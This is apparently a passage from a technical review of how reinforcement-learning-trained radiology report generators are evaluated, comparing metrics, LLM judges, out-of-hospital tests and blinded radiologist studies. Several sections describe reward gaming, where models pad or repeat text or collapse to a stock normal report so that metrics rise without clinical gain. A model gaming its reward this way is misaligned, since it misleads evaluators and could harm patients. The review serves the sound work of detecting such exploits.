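| Normal reports become more common, or macro F1 falls while micro F1 rises | Check F1 for each disease, then add abnormal studies or edited samples |
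| The model reports many more positive findings than the references do | Give precision more weight in the reward |
| More groups have tied rewards | Check whether the samples have become stock reports, then use a finer-grained reward or more samples per image |
| The average reward drops suddenly | Restore the best checkpoint, then strengthen the KL penalty or lower the learning rate |
| The training judge's scores rise but a second judge's don't | Ask radiologists to score reports on which the judges disagree, then repair the training judge |

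## Judging whether the trained model writes better reports

Monitoring helps a team catch exploits during training, but the team still has to find out afterwards whether reinforcement learning improved the model's reports. The fairest comparison is with the SFT model that reinforcement learning started from, on the same images. Comparisons with other published systems mix the effect of the reward with differences in data, model size and writing style.

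### An evaluation procedure

A careful comparison of the two models would include these checks:

1. Score both with at least one clinical metric that shares no component with the reward.
2. Compare the length of their reports with the radiologists', and count repeated sentences.
3. Calculate precision and recall separately for each disease.
4. Repeat the scores on abnormal studies alone, and compare them with the score of a fixed normal report.
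5. Test both models on images from hospitals that supplied no training data.
6. Ask radiologists to compare the two models' reports without knowing which model wrote which.

The first check rules out the metrics combined in a reward as well as the reward itself. For RadVLM-GRPO, Gundersen and colleagues report BERTScore, ROUGE-L, RadGraph F1, CheXbert F1, RadCliQ and GREEN. RadCliQ combines BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and agreement on CheXbert labels, so a policy rewarded with RadCliQ trains on those too. That leaves GREEN and ROUGE-L, and ROUGE-L is a weak measure of clinical content. UniRG's reward covered even more of its evaluation metrics, and RaTEScore was the only clinical one it left out.

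For the third check, it helps to compare how often a model reports a disease in patients who have it and in patients who don't. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from chest CT. A model called CT-CHAT reported atelectasis (partial lung collapse) in 57% of the studies whose reference report mentioned it and in 49% of the others. For NV-Reason-CT, which its developers trained with GRPO, the rates were 47% and 11%. CT-CHAT has the higher recall, but it reports atelectasis so often in the other studies that its finding is almost no evidence that a patient has it.

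### How closely metrics agree with radiologists

In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared automatic metrics, including their own RadCliQ, with the radiologists' error counts in ReXVal. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, BLEU and agreement on CheXpert labels did not match the radiologists' judgements, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable, and RadCliQ did best.

Developers of later metrics have often cited agreement with ReXVal as evidence for their metrics, but none of ReXVal's reports came from a model. Corbière and colleagues also used three other collections. RadEvalExpert has 624 reports by three report generators. RadPref has 200 reports, and Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) built it in *CRIMSON* to test their own metric. MetricEval-BodyCT has 300 CT reports that a language model rewrote, adding up to seven errors to each.

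The table gives Kendall's tau between each score and the radiologists' error counts, using all errors for ReXVal and only clinically significant errors for the others.

| Score | ReXVal | RadEvalExpert | RadPref | MetricEval-BodyCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
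| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Radiologists with each other | 0.81 | – | 0.77 | 0.40 |

RadEvalExpert is the closest of the four to the reports a policy produces, and there BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and RadGraph F1 are essentially unrelated to the number of significant errors. RadCliQ and GREEN do only slightly better. A gain on any of these metrics is therefore weak evidence of fewer significant errors, even if the metric was not part of the reward.

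ReXVal may also be an easier test than it appears. The candidate report's word count alone correlates with the radiologists' error counts at a tau of 0.59, almost as high as RadCliQ's. This is presumably because a longer report has room for more errors. On RadEvalExpert, word count has a tau of 0.24, slightly above CRIMSON's.

Radiologists also disagree with each other, particularly about the type and importance of errors. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ReEvalMed*, analysed ReXVal's six error categories separately. For significant errors, the average correlation between two radiologists' counts ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the category and on how Yu and colleagues had selected the reports. For insignificant errors, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.32. On MetricEval-BodyCT, agreement between radiologists (tau) was 0.69 for all errors but 0.40 for significant ones. This disagreement limits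 how closely a metric can track clinical significance, and it means that a reader study needs several radiologists.

### Dangerous errors and harmless rewording

Li and colleagues tested metrics more directly with 400 clinician-checked pairs of reports. Each pair contained a reference report and a version in which a language model had changed one aspect. Half the changes were clinically significant, such as turning a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one. The other half were harmless, such as describing a "left retrocardiac opacity" as an opacity behind the heart on the left side.

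Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same pairs in *Beyond Scalar Scores* to test whether any cut-off on a metric could separate the two kinds of change. For each metric, they chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on whichever kind of change the metric handled worse. A metric that scored reports at random would get about 50% of each kind right.

| Metric | Average score, dangerous error | Average score, harmless change | Dangerous errors caught | Harmless changes accepted |
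|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | 53.5% | 41.5% |
| CRIMSON | – | – | 75.0% | 80.5% |

The first four metrics did worse than chance, scoring dangerous reports higher than harmless ones. CheXbert F1 and GREEN barely distinguished the two. On ReXVal, BERTScore had looked more reliable than label agreement, but here the order is reversed, so a metric's ranking depends heavily on the reports in the test.

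The test's design makes overlap metrics look worse than they would in ordinary use. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the dangerous pairs, so one word differed among many that matched. In the harmless pairs, they often removed the surrounding text, so the reworded phrase made up most of the report. They did this to prevent general similarity from producing high scores. The gap would be smaller if the reports were of equal length.

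A smaller test of severity gave a similar result. Li and colleagues rewrote four reports at five levels of severity, from style changes to contradictions. Reports with one significant error scored higher on every metric than reports with minor, harmless inaccuracies. Reports that contradicted themselves also scored higher than reports with several significant errors, probably because a contradiction needs only one added sentence.

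Lu and colleagues also asked eight language models to list the differences in each pair and judge their importance. Most caught nearly all the dangerous errors but also treated many harmless changes as dangerous. GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the errors and accepted 42.5% of the harmless changes, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B caught 96.5% and accepted 8.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best balance, catching 91.5% and accepting 84.0%. Having the models find the differences first and judge them in a separate step raised GPT-5.1's acceptance of harmless changes to 69.5% but lowered Claude's to 51.0%.

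An overly strict judge may penalize any paraphrase, so it favors models that copy the radiologists' wording. Reinforcement learning tends to bring a model's style closer to the radiologists' reports, so such a judge could find fewer errors after training even if clinical accuracy had not changed.

### CRIMSON and the value of a finding

CRIMSON has a language model list the abnormal findings in both reports and weight each one by its importance. The weight is 1 for an urgent finding, 0.5 for one that would change the patient's treatment, 0.25 for a minor one and 0 for an expected change such as age-related wear of the spine. The language model also receives the patient's age and the reason for the scan. Normal findings add nothing to the score, so a report-writing model cannot raise its score by listing them.

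If the reference contains at least one weighted finding and the score is not negative, the formula is

$$S = \frac{C - F}{W},$$

where $W$ is the total weight of the reference's findings, $F$ the weight of the false findings, and $C$ the credit for matched findings. A matched finding of weight $w$ with one significant mistake in its description earns $w \times w/(w + 0.5)$ instead of $w$. A score of 0 means that the report is no more useful than a standard normal one, and a negative score means that it is worse. If the reference is also normal, a normal report scores 1.

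Suppose CRIMSON gives the small right effusion from the earlier example a weight of 0.5. Report B, which describes it correctly in other words, scores 1. A report that places the effusion on the left scores 0.5, and Report A, which wrongly states that there is no effusion, scores 0. GREEN gave Report A and the wrong-side report 0.67 each. CRIMSON's ranking makes more clinical sense, although a report that never mentions the effusion also scores 0.

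CRIMSON ranked the reports correctly in all 30 cases of RadJudge, a set of difficult comparisons on which three radiologists had agreed. GREEN passed 10 cases, CheXbert F1 passed 8 and ROUGE-L passed 2. Baharoon and colleagues wrote both the metric and the test, and several of RadJudge's ten categories correspond to features they had built into CRIMSON, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it performs on other cases. The independent results on ReEvalMed and MetricEval-BodyCT are more convincing.

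CRIMSON would be less suitable as a reward without changes. If the reference will contain either one urgent finding or nothing abnormal, correctly mentioning the finding raises the score from 0 to 1, while falsely mentioning it lowers the score from 1 to −0.5. Mentioning the finding therefore raises the expected score only if its probability is above 60%. For a finding with a weight of 0.5, the threshold is 57%. The formula would therefore make a policy slightly less likely to mention a possible pneumothorax than an equally probable effusion.

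### RadMatch and the padding test

RadMatch compares reports in three steps. A language model first extracts every finding from each report, including normal ones, then matches findings that describe the same thing. Finally, fixed rules and the language model grade the differences, such as a wrong side or size. The main score is the number of clinically significant errors. Unlike CRIMSON, RadMatch counts it as an error when a report omits a normal finding that matters, such as the absence of a blood clot in the lungs when the scan was done to look for one.

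Three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies, with one radiologist per study. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors. They agreed less often with its ratings of significance, keeping only 75 of 100 errors it had labelled significant and downgrading most of the rest. The radiologists saw RadMatch's decisions before giving their own, which probably raised the agreement.

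The three steps make a score easier to check but not clearly more accurate. When Corbière and colleagues asked the same language model directly for the number of significant errors, its answer agreed with radiologists about as well, with a tau of 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert. The raw error count from GREEN's own model reached 0.79 on ReXVal, the same as RadMatch, so much of RadMatch's advantage over the GREEN score may come from counting errors instead of calculating a ratio. Scores from different judges are not comparable. Language models that agreed almost equally well with radiologists counted between 1.40 and 1.62 errors per report on ReXVal, so an evaluation before and after training must use the same judge and version.

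To test for padding, the team altered all 200 ReXVal candidates in three ways and measured the average change in each score.

| Addition to the report | RadMatch errors (fewer is better) | GREEN (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole report again | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| Five generic normal statements | +0.08 | −0.06 |
| Three hedged abnormal statements | +2.33 | −0.32 |

Repetition raised GREEN but left RadMatch unchanged for 94.5% of reports. The rise in GREEN confirms the weakness that led to CheXagent's repetitive reports. Generic normal statements lowered GREEN in this test, perhaps because ReXVal's references are Impressions, which list few normal structures. If the reference were a detailed Findings section, the same statements could match it and raise the score.

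Repeating every report barely changed GREEN's agreement with radiologists, which was 0.63 with repetition and 0.62 without. A correlation study would therefore not have revealed this exploit, because all the scores rose together. RadMatch neither rewards nor penalises repetition, so evaluators still need to measure length separately.

### A report that ignores the image

A fixed normal report is a useful baseline for any metric. The older paper *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation* found that the systems of its time performed no better than baselines that did not use the image. Corbière and colleagues ran a similar test on current models, using a typical normal report from each training set, unchanged, for every patient.

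On CT-RATE, a chest CT dataset, five common metrics (ROUGE-L, BERTScore, RadGraph F1, RadCliQ and GREEN) ranked this fixed report first, ahead of 11 trained models. RadMatch ranked it third, behind NV-Reason-CT and one other model, and CheXbert F1 ranked it last. If reinforcement learning reduced a CT model to one stock normal report, the five metrics that ranked the fixed report first could show an improvement.

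Chest X-ray models do slightly better. On MIMIC-CXR, the fixed report had 2.53 significant errors per study, and only three of ten models had fewer. The best, CheXagent-2, had 2.08. It missed or contradicted 1.45 of the reference's significant findings per study, compared with 2.48 for the fixed report, but added 0.63 unsupported ones. CheXOne, a model trained with GRPO, had 2.27 errors. The two models differ in many ways besides the use of reinforcement learning, so CheXagent-2's lead does not show that reinforcement learning is harmful.

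Test sets with mostly normal studies make such differences hard to detect. On IU-Xray, the fixed report had only 0.38 significant errors per study, and no model was significantly better. Results on abnormal studies alone would show more clearly whether a model has learned to find disease. RadMatch also assumes the reference is complete, so some of the unsupported findings may be real.

### Results from other hospitals

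ReXrank, a public leaderboard for chest X-ray reports, compares models on four test sets: 10,000 private studies from 67 US sites in the ReXGradient collection, 2,347 from MIMIC-CXR, 590 from IU-Xray and 200 from CheXpert Plus. Its default score is the reciprocal of RadCliQ. When Liu and colleagues published UniRG, it led on all four sets. Its score was more than 50% higher than the next model's on ReXGradient and IU-Xray, which means its RadCliQ was more than a third lower.

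UniRG's lead on the leaderboard is less decisive than it sounds. Its reward used RadCliQ's components and weights, so the model was trained to raise the score used to rank it. It was also trained on other studies from all four collections.

To test generalisation better, Liu and colleagues trained a version without IU-Xray, then tested it on IU-Xray and on 11,815 private studies from other US facilities. It scored higher than the earlier models on both, and on the private studies it also had the best CheXbert F1 for the common diseases. This is good evidence that the complete system works outside its training hospitals. The comparison does not show what reinforcement learning contributed, because it leaves out UniRG's own SFT model.

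UniRG's lead over MedVersa and MedGemma in error counts has a similar limitation, because CheXprompt, which counted the errors, was also part of UniRG's reward. Even by this favourable measure, nearly four in five of UniRG's reports contained two or more errors. Corbière and colleagues did not include UniRG among the ten chest X-ray models they evaluated with RadMatch, so there is no RadMatch result to check this lead against.

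Other models trained with reinforcement learning did less well on unfamiliar data. IU-Xray was not in CheXOne's training data, and there CheXOne left 0.44 significant errors per study, significantly more than the fixed normal report's 0.38. It found more of the significant findings than any other model, but it also added more false ones than the best systems. NV-Reason-CT beat the fixed report on CT-RATE, which was in its training data, with 1.67 errors compared with 2.11. On three CT datasets from elsewhere it did worse than the fixed report:

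- 2.67 errors compared with 2.39 on CTRG-Chest
- 2.79 compared with 2.41 on AMOS-MM
- 5.80 compared with 5.34 on Merlin-CT

The effect of reinforcement learning is clearer when researchers also test the SFT model on the same outside data. Zhang and colleagues did this for EditGRPO on IU-Xray and found a modest gain in an average made up mostly of CheXbert scores. Astra's gain over its SFT model was larger on outside CT datasets than on familiar ones. Both results suggest that gains from training on clinical rewards can carry over to other hospitals, at least for naming diseases.

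### Blinded review by radiologists

*DobicVLM* shows how a reward can miss what doctors value. Its developers trained MedGemma-4B, a 4-billion-parameter medical model, on about 1,000 chest X-rays and reports from one health facility. They used SFT first, then GRPO with the checklist-based reward described earlier. Two radiologists and two other doctors then rated reports on 69 new cases without knowing which model had written them. The table shows the share of reports the doctors found acceptable on each criterion.

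| Criterion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MedGemma-4B | DobicVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate impression | 10.7% | 26.3% | 27.2% |
| Medical terminology | 82.3% | 83.2% | 86.5% |
| Few invented findings | 41.0% | 68.8% | 65.1% |
| Completeness | 70.0% | 62.7% | 60.2% |
| Appropriate referral | 36.1% | 48.3% | 30.9% |

DobicVLM's impressions were accurate in only 27.2% of ratings, though the reviewers rejected impressions even for minor omissions. The gain over MedGemma-4B was 0.9 percentage points, too small to mean much with 69 cases. Completeness fell slightly even though the reward included a checklist of anatomy, which suggests that a report can name more structures without describing them adequately. The largest change was the fall in appropriate referrals, which the developers attribute to the reward because it compared only the Impression with the reference and gave no credit for recommendations.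 Because the comparison is with the model before SFT, either training stage could have caused these changes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a larger study in *A Reasoning-Enabled Vision–Language Foundation Model for Chest X-ray Interpretation*. They tested CheXOne, a model trained with reinforcement learning, with 11 radiologists. Five were residents, who are still in training, and six were attending radiologists, who review and sign the residents' reports.

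In a blinded comparison, the attending radiologists preferred CheXOne's report in 30% of cases and the resident's in 45%, and considered them equal in 25%. The paper describes this as CheXOne being comparable or better in 55% of cases, but by the same count, the residents were comparable or better in 70%. The attending radiologists left 25% of CheXOne's reports and 30% of the residents' unedited. They changed the content of 47% of CheXOne's reports and 45% of the residents'.

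Residents took 65 seconds on average to edit a draft from CheXOne and 179 seconds to write a report from scratch. Attending radiologists took about as long to review CheXOne's drafts as residents' reports, so longer reviews did not offset the time residents saved. But the attendings complained that CheXOne compared images with earlier scans when it had received no earlier scan. These comparisons persisted after reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the training reports, which often contain such comparisons.

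This is good evidence that the drafts are useful, but it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning improved them, because the radiologists did not see reports from the model before reinforcement learning. The paper's before-and-after comparison uses multiple-choice questions about X-rays, on which accuracy rose from 89.2% to 96.2%. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) describes a reader study in which radiologists worked without AI, with a list of predicted abnormalities, or with the model's full reasoning and report. That design can measure whether the reasoning and report help more than the list, but it also doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed.

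The direct test is to show radiologists two reports on the same image, one from the SFT model and one from the final model, in random order, and ask which they prefer. No large reader study appears to have done this. If radiologists preferred the final model's report in 60% of the pairs where they had a preference, a study would need about 194 such pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If they judged a quarter of all pairs equal, as in the CheXOne study, it would need about 260 images. Reviews of this size are feasible. For *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, five radiologists took part in a blinded assessment of 300 cases.
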